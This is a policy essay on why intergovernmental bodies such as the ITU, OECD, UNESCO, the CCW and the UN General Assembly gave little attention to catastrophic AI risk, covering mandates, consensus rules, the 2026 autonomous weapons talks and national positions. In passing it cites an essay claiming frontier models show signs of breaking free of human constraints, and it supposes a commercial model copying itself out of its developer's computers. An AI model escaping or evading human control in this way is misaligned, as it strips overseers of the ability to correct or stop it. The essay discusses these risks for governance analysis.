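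European governments wanted to limit the ITU's work on AI. Their draft, *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs and the 2030 Sustainable Development* (2022), came from CEPT, the regional association of postal and telecommunications authorities. It acknowledged that AI raised many social and ethical questions, but placed a large share of them "outside the mandate of the ITU". CEPT wrote that other UN agencies and international institutions were dealing with these questions and that the ITU should avoid duplicating their work. It listed several such initiatives, including the OECD's expert group and UNICRI's centre in The Hague.

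Canada and the United States submitted a separate draft, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), with nearly the same title as the final resolution. American companies also wanted a narrow text. USCIB, a US business group, had been wary of ITU work on AI because it feared that policies without clear limits could stifle innovation. But it supported work on how AI could make telecommunications more efficient and widen access to them, which it considered within the ITU's mandate.

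The final text followed that approach closely. In ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), governments told the agency to act "within its mandate and core competencies". They wanted it to study how AI could improve networks and to encourage networks that could support AI. They acknowledged "opportunities and challenges" but named no specific risk from AI. The resolution omits the European sentence about social and ethical issues, so it does not record that such issues existed or that they belonged elsewhere.

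This restraint was reasonable because telecommunications engineers have no special knowledge of extinction or bias in hiring, and several agencies doing the same work would waste money. But a division of labour only works if someone covers the subjects that others leave out. The OECD's expert group had finished its work in 2019 with principles that did not mention catastrophe, and UNICRI had turned to policing. European officials could honestly believe that other institutions were handling the wider issues, even though none of the institutions they listed was clearly responsible for the largest one.

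In the ITU's later work, existing technical committees, called study groups, each took the part of AI that matched their subject. The Secretary-General reported in ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) that a review had found more than 100 AI activities, and that staff had asked for extra funding. One study group had written a standard for AI's environmental impact, and others worked on broadcasting, smart cities and speech quality in phone networks. The study group on security was developing standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), including ways to establish an agent's identity. These standards might help people trace and stop an agent that misbehaves, although the report presents them as ordinary security work.

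Asia-Pacific governments used the same approach for AI safety. APT's *New Res (AI)* records a joint proposal for ITU standards work to ensure "safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". It lists a lead contact from China and others from India, Malaysia and Iran. By specifying "in telecommunications/ICTs", the sponsors brought safety within the ITU's mandate and limited it to communication networks.

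### How far a mandate could stretch

A narrow mandate did not always exclude extreme or distant possibilities. In the same 2026 report, ITU said an academic advisory body was preparing a study that would cover AGI. Governments had not changed Resolution 214 since 2022, and it does not mention AGI. Advisers can evidently study a subject their mandate was not written for, but a study of AGI need not address its dangers, and an advisory report does not commit governments to anything.

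The OECD offers a better test. In October 2022, an OECD foresight unit outside the digital economy committee discussed existential risk from AI at a workshop. The unit and the committee served the same member governments, so the OECD's overall mandate cannot have kept the subject out of the 2019 principles. The committee had a narrower remit, which its delegates had agreed to only a year before the Council adopted the principles.

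The General Assembly, by contrast, had a mandate broad enough for governments to discuss catastrophic risks from AI, but one of them still had to want to raise the subject. Some delegates had heard Bostrom and Tegmark in person, yet the Assembly did not adopt a general resolution on AI until March 2024.

Mandates explain much of what the organizations produced, and help explain why UNICRI wrote guides for police and the Council of Europe wrote a human rights treaty. They explain less well why catastrophic risk was missing, since almost all the organizations could have addressed it within their mandates. UNICRI could have covered it under CBRN terrorism, the Council of Europe under the right to life, and the OECD under unreasonable safety risks. The ITU had the weakest connection, although an AI-assisted attack that disabled communications across a continent would surely have fallen within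 its mandate.

Mandates affected how much explaining a proposal needed. An official at UNICRI who suggested a study of facial recognition did not have to explain why a crime institute should do it. A colleague who suggested a study of loss of control would have had to explain this before anyone considered the study itself, and then find a donor who accepted the explanation. Many officials with limited time would choose the first project even if they thought the second was more important. This probably mattered more than any formal prohibition, but it is hard to prove because people rarely write down the proposals they decide not to make.

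Governments that dislike a subject for other reasons can also use mandates to argue against it. A delegate can say that a topic belongs elsewhere without calling it unimportant, and the record may not show which the delegate believed. Governments can also try to write the objection into the mandate. Before the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed changes to Resolution 214 that would prohibit the agency from supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The proposal would also remove references to shared concerns and replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that his government would use the new term for AI in general, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*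 (2026), so the change did not signal an interest in AI beyond human abilities.

The Doha conference ended on 27 November. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reported that the agreed priorities for AI were secure and interoperable use, international standards, and skills for developing countries. Governments had given the ITU similar subjects four years earlier. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that only authorized ITU users could read the provisional final texts, so the public could not yet check whether any of the American wording had survived.

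## How consensus rules filtered contested risks

Most of the intergovernmental bodies that wrote about AI worked by consensus, so one government could block a proposal even if it fitted the body's mandate and every other member supported it. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a few governments used this power to prevent treaty negotiations for years. There is much less evidence that any government used it to keep catastrophic risk out of the early AI principles.

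### Who can block a text

The OECD's founding treaty gives each member a veto over recommendations. Article 6 of the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) requires the "mutual agreement of all the Members", but it also lets a government abstain. The others can then adopt the recommendation, which does not apply to the abstainer. A government that disliked a sentence about extinction could therefore have abstained from the 2019 Recommendation without blocking it. But abstaining over one sentence would have been drastic, and most governments would have asked for different wording first.

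Reaching consensus is slow, but the OECD partly credits it for members' strong commitment to carrying out the organization's legal instruments. About 270 are in force, and the vast majority are not binding.

UNESCO's constitution lets members adopt a recommendation by majority vote and a convention by a two-thirds vote, so no single government could have vetoed the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Members still sought general agreement, and all 193 adopted it. Outvoting a large country would have gained the supporters little, since each government would decide for itself whether to follow the recommendation.

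UN arms talks have stricter consensus rules. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons, decide even a meeting's agenda by consensus.

### Clearing the brackets

Delegates usually negotiate over a shared draft. When a delegation cannot accept a phrase, the chair puts square brackets around it, sometimes with an alternative beside it. Negotiators must resolve the brackets before the meeting can adopt the text. They can delete the phrase, offer the objector a concession elsewhere, or look for wording that both sides can accept. New wording is often the easiest solution when the deadline is a few hours away. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" also help, because a government that does not want to act can decide that action would not be appropriate.

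In 2026, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons changed how it described such a weapon. Earlier drafts had included "functionally integrated technological components", which limited the definition to parts with a meaningful link to the weapon. The adopted report refers to weapons and components "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms they might understand differently. Aurel Sari, the legal scholar who wrote the article, doubts that the meaning is the same. In a network where many sensors send data to many weapons, components can operate together in loose and changing combinations, so nobody may be able to say in advance which belong to the weapon. The new phrase was easier to accept partly because it left that question open.

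Vague wording lets each government endorse a principle while keeping its own interpretation and policies. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. Applied to facial recognition, the principle leads to bans in the European Union, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity.

This kind of editing is particularly likely to obscure catastrophic risk, because a sentence about human extinction, once made vague, becomes a sentence about safety in general. Readers can still recognise the subject of a vague sentence about fairness.

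### An illustration with numbers

A simple model illustrates why the number of members matters, though its probabilities do not come from data. Suppose each of n members independently objects to an item with probability p. The item survives only if nobody objects, so its chance of survival is (1 − p)^n, which falls as n grows.

| Members | Chance of survival if p = 2% | Chance of survival if p = 0.2% |
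|---|---|---|
| 36 (the OECD in 2019) | 48% | 93% |
| 128 (the CCW in 2026) | 8% | 77% |
| 193 (UNESCO in 2021) | 2% | 68% |

When p is 2%, almost every government would accept the item, but it has only about an even chance of passing at the OECD and almost none in a 193-member body that requires consensus. The last column shows that if a vaguer phrase makes each member ten times less likely to object, the item's chance of passing among 193 members rises from 2% to 68%. This gives drafters a strong reason to soften a text before anyone has complained.

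Governments do not object independently, however. They consult allies and regional groups, and many follow another country's lead. If the 193 members acted as ten blocs, each with a 2% chance of objecting, the item would survive 82% of the time. Governments also trade, accepting a sentence they dislike in return for one they want, so whether one item survives depends on what else is in the text.

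The model's most serious error for arms talks is giving every member the same probability of objecting, p. Suppose that one of the CCW's 128 parties is certain to object and the other 127 are certain to agree. The average probability of an objection is then below 1%, and the formula gives the item a 37% chance of reaching consensus. The real chance is zero, as it would be in a group of any size with one member certain to object.

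### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person operating them, at an informal CCW meeting of experts in 2014. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first being that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to such weapons. Many governments wanted the review conference in December 2021 to open treaty negotiations, but the parties could agree only on more expert talks. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate elements of a possible "instrument", without specifying whether it would be legally binding.

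The experts adopted those elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari called this a significant diplomatic breakthrough, even though the definition left key questions unresolved.

By then most parties wanted to go further. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal did not specify what the protocol should prohibit, which gave other governments less to object to.

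Fewer states supported firmer commitments. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Guardian*. More than 70 supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument, according to the same website's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites the Red Cross. A group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. These counts come from different organizations, so the comparison is rough.

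Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposing a timetable for binding rules. The US government largely preferred to let each country set its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Britain did not join the call by the 50 states. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) attributed the Russian and American resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons.

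### The night of 20 November 2026

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail the bargaining that followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and this may influence the account of governments' motives. The changes in wording are easier to check, and other reports confirm the most important one.

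Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in brackets. Delegates had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They had also argued over what the protocol would do, and the resulting sentence suggested that it would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

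On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what this meant, since the CCW is already a framework convention with separate protocols under it. That night the majority changed the proposal to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that governments would presume to be a protocol, and finally dropped that presumption.

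At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Russia's head of delegation had reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the other delegations had little to gain by offering concessions, because the Russian delegation could not agree to negotiations in return.

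The parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

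Governments discussed autonomous weapons and described them in a common text, but the consensus rule stopped the majority from turning that work into a legal obligation. Any party can use the rule again to block the new instrument when it is ready.

### The laws of war and the scale of harm

Governments designed the CCW to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and one of its five protocols covers blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons fit this tradition because a machine might mistake a civilian for a soldier, and it may be unclear who should answer for the mistake. With this focus, the CCW talks may not have prepared diplomats to discuss catastrophic risk, even though they were the UN's longest-running discussion of AI that kills people.

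Neither problem depends on how many people die. The experts' 2026 definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator intervening. A drone that can kill one person meets this definition, as does a swarm that can kill thousands. Thoni similarly described the next two years' work as deciding which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones governments could regulate.

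The talks also dealt with a different control problem from loss of control, in which people want to stop a system and cannot. An army that launches an autonomous weapon has chosen to let it select targets. Requiring a person to approve each strike would settle who decides to kill, but it would do little about a system that could get around its operator.

Campaigners outside the negotiations sometimes described the issue in larger terms. According to the Associated Press report, Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy and humanitarian groups had framed it as an existential debate. The UN and the Red Cross warned of a "moral red line" in a joint appeal in August 2026, The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). That warning is serious but does not necessarily concern large-scale harm, since a machine could cross a moral line by killing one person.

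Max Tegmark, who had briefed UN delegates on AI risk in 2015, also criticised the Geneva outcome. Although he was a prominent campaigner on extreme AI risk, he appealed to diplomats in the language of the laws of war. ABC News quoted him as saying that governments had agreed to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

This focus came from the convention's purpose, not from vetoes. Governments had settled that purpose in 1980, and the focus was present from the start of the talks in 2014. A party could have argued that autonomous weapons might cause mass deaths, but to get rules under the CCW it would still have had to connect that argument to humanitarian law.

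### Voting in the General Assembly

In the General Assembly, governments can vote when consensus fails. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Under the CCW's consensus rule, either Russia or Belarus could have blocked it alone. The resolution provided for consultations in New York open to all UN members, but did not create binding rules on the weapons.

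Voting can also save a treaty that fails to win consensus. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. However, the treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia has not. A majority could produce a treaty on autonomous weapons this way, but the countries that build the most advanced ones might stay out. Løvold argues that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments that prefer to stay can reasonably reply that a weak agreement that includes Russia and the United States may achieve more than a strong one without them.

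The veto is a weaker explanation for the UN's silence on catastrophic AI risk because the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, and neither Russia nor the United States could have vetoed one. The lack of a resolution before 2024 suggests a shortage of willing sponsors more than a blocking minority, though some governments may have held back because they wanted the large AI powers' support.

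### Consensus texts that named catastrophe

Governments later agreed on much stronger language about AI. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the United States and China supported, refers to the potential for "catastrophic" harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also points to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had contributions from 33 countries. That report covers loss of control and records that some experts fear "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It is weaker evidence of agreement between governments than the declaration, because contributing to a scientific assessment does not commit a government to its contents.

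The size of the group may explain part of the difference. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration. With 29 participants and p at 2%, an item in the model has a 56% chance of passing without objection, compared with 2% among UNESCO's 193 members. Britain also chose whom to invite, whereas UNESCO could not leave out a member that was likely to object.

The OECD provides a better test because its consensus rule stayed the same and its membership barely changed. In 2019 its 36 members adopted principles without a clause on overriding or shutting down a misbehaving AI system. In 2024 its 38 members added one. Under the model, two more members should have made agreement slightly harder, and the unchanged rule cannot explain the new clause. Either somebody proposed the clause for the first time, or governments had become less likely to object to it.

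The weapons talks suggest that governments guard most closely against wording that could lead to binding limits. In Geneva, Russia refused the word "negotiate" in a decision about future meetings because negotiations might have led to limits on its weapons. At Bletchley, governments accepted the word "catastrophic" in a declaration that imposed no legal duties. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations were not binding either, so their members had less reason to resist a sentence about catastrophic risk, although some might still have objected that the danger was speculative. The best-known deletion of long-term risks from an AI text, in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, took place among invited experts, who were not negotiating for governments.

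## What member states wanted on the agenda

Few governments proposed anything on catastrophic risk from AI before 2023, so there was little for others to veto. Governments' priorities are easier to establish from 2023 on, because the subject had reached the UN and delegates had to respond to it in public. These later statements are only indirect evidence about earlier years, since governments may have changed their minds. But some of their underlying interests had barely changed. For example, a country that lacked computing power and engineers in 2018 usually still lacked them in 2023.

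### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain held the presidency that month, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed the meeting among Britain's signature events.

The gravest warnings came from the invited speakers. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Secretary-General Guterres told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He argued that the UN Charter's concern for succeeding generations gave the organization a clear mandate to deal with long-term global risks, including AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and suggested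 a Council working group on it. Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons.

In reply, most governments talked about disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and better tools for peacekeepers. Among the fifteen members, only Mozambique used the phrase "existential risk". Its deputy foreign minister said that if credible evidence of such a risk emerged, governments would need to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI. Ecuador's delegate raised the problem of ensuring that AI's discoveries "serve us rather than destroy us". Albania's delegate mentioned warnings about the future of civilization but attributed them to people who were "more alarmist". The American delegate listed misinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses.

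Only Russia openly doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Its delegate, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said the choice of venue was "not obvious" and that specialised UN groups were already discussing the military and cyber aspects. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace, and he read out its answer, which named cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats. He then told the Council that the system agreed with him that the connection was artificial. (Its answer had begun by saying that AI could pose certain threats.)

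Brazil and Ghana accepted that the Council had a role but did not want it to take over the subject. Brazil thought it premature to view AI mainly as a security matter, since its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses. It preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion because every UN member belongs to it. Ghana said that the wider membership, not the Council alone, should develop principles. Both governments still took the risks seriously. Brazil warned sternly about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction, and Ghana drew a comparison with the history of atomic weapons.

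Brazil and Ghana gave equal participation as their reason, a good one because most UN members have no seat on the Council and five countries hold a permanent veto there. Russia is one of the five, so it must have had other reasons. One may have been its opposition to any supranational body to oversee AI, which Polyanskiy stated in his speech. A Council that treated AI as a threat to peace might have gone on to discuss such a body.

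The Security Council routinely deals with mass death, but in the General Assembly, governments took up AI as an economic and social subject. Brazil and Ghana may not have intended this side effect of preferring the Assembly.

### Developing countries and access

Most developing countries asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. Mozambique's delegate told the Council that data, computing power, electricity and skills were unevenly distributed, and called for a global digital pact under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge. Polyanskiy, citing UN figures, said 89% of people in Europe had internet access, compared with 25% in low-income countries.

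A government in that position has practical reasons to prefer a development framing. If the problem is unequal access, richer states ought to provide money, training and technology. The usual remedy for catastrophic risk is restraint, which may protect poorer countries but does not help them build power stations or data centres. These governments can also observe the harm of missing out on a useful technology for themselves, whereas in 2023 most of what they knew about dangerous models came from a few companies and foreign governments.

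Developing countries disagreed about regulation. Ecuador wanted a legally binding international framework for AI, and Gabon wanted the UN to develop rules with real control mechanisms. The United Arab Emirates, much richer than either, warned against overregulation and said emerging countries needed flexible rules. A government could want access to AI and still take its dangers seriously. Mozambique, for example, asked for shared technology and a conditional treaty in the same speech.

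### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted a general resolution on AI without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States had drafted the text, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024). When the draft was circulated on 11 March, it had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia but not China. By the day of adoption, more than 120 other countries backed it (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024), and China had become a co-sponsor (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024).

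China introduced its own resolution a little over three months later. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need, which the UN calls "capacity-building". The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more than 140 co-sponsors and four rounds of consultations among member states in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

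| | March 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Main purpose | Trustworthy AI that supports sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Risks in the preamble | Digital divides, inequality, bias, discrimination, false information, loss of privacy and other rights, accidents, malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", and widening digital divides |
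| Military AI | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |

The two lead sponsors, the United States and China, sought developing countries' votes for different purposes, but in both resolutions the Assembly first resolves to bridge the digital divides between and within countries. The United States then used its text to promote human rights, testing and national regulation, while China promoted training, technology transfer and investment. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that most people, especially in developing countries, did not yet have real access to AI, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

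China's July text kept only part of the March text's wording on risk. Both preambles refer to the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. The March text follows this with a long list of harms, while the July text says only that such conduct "could pose potential risks and challenges" and gives no examples. China may have disliked the references to privacy and false information, or may have thought that a resolution about training did not need them. The July text still mentions human rights several times and asks governments to counteract racism and algorithmic bias.

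China added two provisions that match its complaints about American trade policy. In the first, governments called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. In the second, they noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder innovation. The provisions plausibly relate to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Chinese officials had been criticising for some time, although neither mentions chips or export controls. The United States could accept both because it could maintain that its restrictions were lawful.

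Neither resolution mentions catastrophe, extinction or loss of control, although the United States and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley the previous November. The sponsors tabled both resolutions under an agenda item on following up UN conferences "in the economic, social and related fields", and a paragraph on runaway AI would not have served that purpose. It also would not have helped the sponsors win the support of as many developing countries as possible, which both wanted.

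The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used stronger language when speaking about the March text. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes her as saying AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that could undermine political debate. Guterres had similarly applied the word "existential" to disinformation in 2021.

Parts of the American text would still help against larger dangers. Governments encouraged testing before release, systems for reporting incidents, and sharing information about the risks of AI systems, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". They went further only on human rights, asking states to stop using systems that could not comply with human rights law or that posed undue risks to those rights.

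Developing countries could work with both the United States and China, and the rivalry gave governments such as Zambia's a chance to get offers of help from each. Zambia was one of the first sponsors of the American draft, and it also co-hosted a high-level meeting with China on AI capacity-building, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*.

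### Leaving out military AI

Both resolutions exclude military AI. The March resolution defines its subject as systems "in the non-military domain", and the July resolution states that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Council of Europe's members had made a similar choice in their treaty.

Governments kept the same separation in September 2025. The Security Council debated AI, including its military aspects. The next day the General Assembly began its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular forum for governments, and concentrated on social, economic and scientific questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

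Some of the reasons are on record. Russia had told the Council in 2023 that duplicating the work of the autonomous weapons talks would be counterproductive. The United States had proposed its own political declaration on military AI, which other governments could choose to endorse. Under it, armed forces would keep AI accountable to a human chain of command. It is fairly safe to infer that the major military powers liked being able to sponsor broad principles on AI without restricting their own forces. The sponsors also avoided bringing in a dispute that had divided governments in Geneva for a decade.

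The Assembly's main AI texts were limited to civilian AI, so they left out some catastrophic risks. They could not include Guterres's July 2023 request that governments agree humans must always control nuclear weapons, or his call for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that work without human control.

The exclusion of military AI does much less to explain why other dangers were absent from the agenda. Companies develop most frontier models for ordinary customers. A chatbot that helps a novice make a pathogen is a civilian product, and so is a commercial model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. Governments could have addressed both cases without discussing military AI. Models used by both a bank and a defence ministry are harder to classify, since the same system moves in or out of scope depending on the customer.

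### The United States after 2024

The March 2024 resolution encouraged countries to follow "their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" and repeatedly linked safeguards to innovation. It did not create an international authority. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 therefore altered the American attitude to international cooperation more than the American position on who should regulate AI.

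The tone still changed greatly. Thomas-Greenfield had celebrated 193 countries choosing together "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement for handling a future AI disaster. Kratsios repeated this position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

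President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management. News reports differed on what kind of regulation he said he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) had "any form of globalist regulation". In the first version, he opposes strict rules at home as well as abroad, and in the second, only international ones. The second is closer to what Kratsios had been saying for a year, but that does not prove Trump said it.

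The US government rejected global governance of AI but was still willing to control other countries' access to it by itself. Business Standard also reported that, days before the speech, the Commerce Department had issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences. The rule was meant to keep advanced computing power from China and other adversaries.

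American reluctance explains why the early texts were weak better than it explains why they favoured near-term harms over catastrophic ones. Emphasising innovation plainly suits a country with so many leading AI companies, but rules on bias and privacy also impose costs on those companies, and the US government still accepted the OECD's principles on both in 2019, during Trump's first term.

### China on sovereignty and survival

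China's delegate at the 2023 Council meeting, Zhang Jun, wanted each country to govern AI in line with its national conditions, and developing countries to have more decision-making power. He accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing others' technological progress. He was also more explicit about control than the American delegate, saying that the international community must prevent risks beyond human control and that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".

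By November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published an essay describing the danger in much stronger terms. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop goals that people had not intended and could even threaten human survival. Three days after the essay appeared, at the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

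The essay kept China's older themes alongside the warning. Qing Yuan cited World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries had 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. The essay defended each state's right to choose its own regulatory model and blamed unnamed countries for export controls and for setting up small circles outside the UN. Qing Yuan argued that these practices were seriously eroding the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI.

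As a result, the essay's proposals are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan recommended that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust through practical projects. Rivals could reasonably begin this way, but these projects would do little about a model that had escaped human control.

The motives behind this journal essay are uncertain, and it is not a negotiating position. Its combination of themes is convenient for China, which can present itself as a defender of human survival and of poorer countries' access to technology, and use both claims to argue for UN institutions and against American chip controls. The concern about survival may still be sincere, since the Chinese leadership would have as much to lose from an uncontrollable AI system as anyone else.

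### The EU's rules and Britain's specialism

European Union members mostly approached AI through existing rights and regulation. At the 2023 Council meeting, Malta's delegate described the EU's AI Act, then still under negotiation, as human-centric, innovation-friendly and based on fundamental rights and the rule of law. France said it was working on rules through the EU and the Council of Europe. Its delegate warned above all of disinformation, including campaigns that accompanied Russia's war against Ukraine.

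The EU could use this framing immediately because its institutions already regulated data protection, discrimination and the safety of products sold in the single market. Malta also wanted a global agreement on common standards. The EU would gain if other countries adopted something like its rules, because European companies would then face fewer competitors with lighter obligations. It had less to gain from a focus on frontier risk, since most of the leading laboratories were in the United States and China.

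Britain was in a different position. Cleverly told the Council that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety that autumn because many pioneering AI companies and leading safety researchers were based there. He also warned that AI could aid the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. Britain had left the EU in 2020 and could no longer shape EU law from inside. It may have chosen frontier safety as a subject in which it could still lead, though this is an inference about motive.

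Later British governments continued to raise the subject. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always retain control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

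The proposed compact has four parts. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

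These aims go well beyond the principles that G20 leaders welcomed in 2019, which had no clause on intervening when a system misbehaves. But the G20 also works by consensus, and the United States is a member. Burnham will need either a change in the American position or a text that Washington does not regard as global governance. Voluntary standards might qualify, but an international inspectorate would not.

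### Who gains from a catastrophic framing

Governments outside the main AI powers have reason to take seriously the political case against putting catastrophe first. If the most capable models pose the greatest danger, the companies that build them and the governments that can test them become the main authorities on that danger. Those governments may write the rules in small groups. The rules may restrict who can buy advanced chips or train large models, which does little harm to countries that already have both. Meanwhile, poorer states wait for help with problems they already have.

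Some of the evidence for this comes from people who take catastrophic risk seriously. Clark told the Security Council that companies had an information advantage over governments, and warned that without better ways to test AI, regulation could serve the companies. Cleverly treated Britain's AI industry as a qualification for leadership. China's complaints about exclusive clubs are part of the same argument, although China has leading laboratories of its own.

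The reply is that a catastrophe would spread beyond the countries that caused it. A pathogen designed with AI assistance, for example, would reach places with no AI industry, and poorer countries with fewer hospitals would probably suffer more deaths and recover more slowly. Those countries would also have had the least influence over the decisions that led to the catastrophe. On this view, poorer states have the strongest grounds to demand limits on frontier AI.

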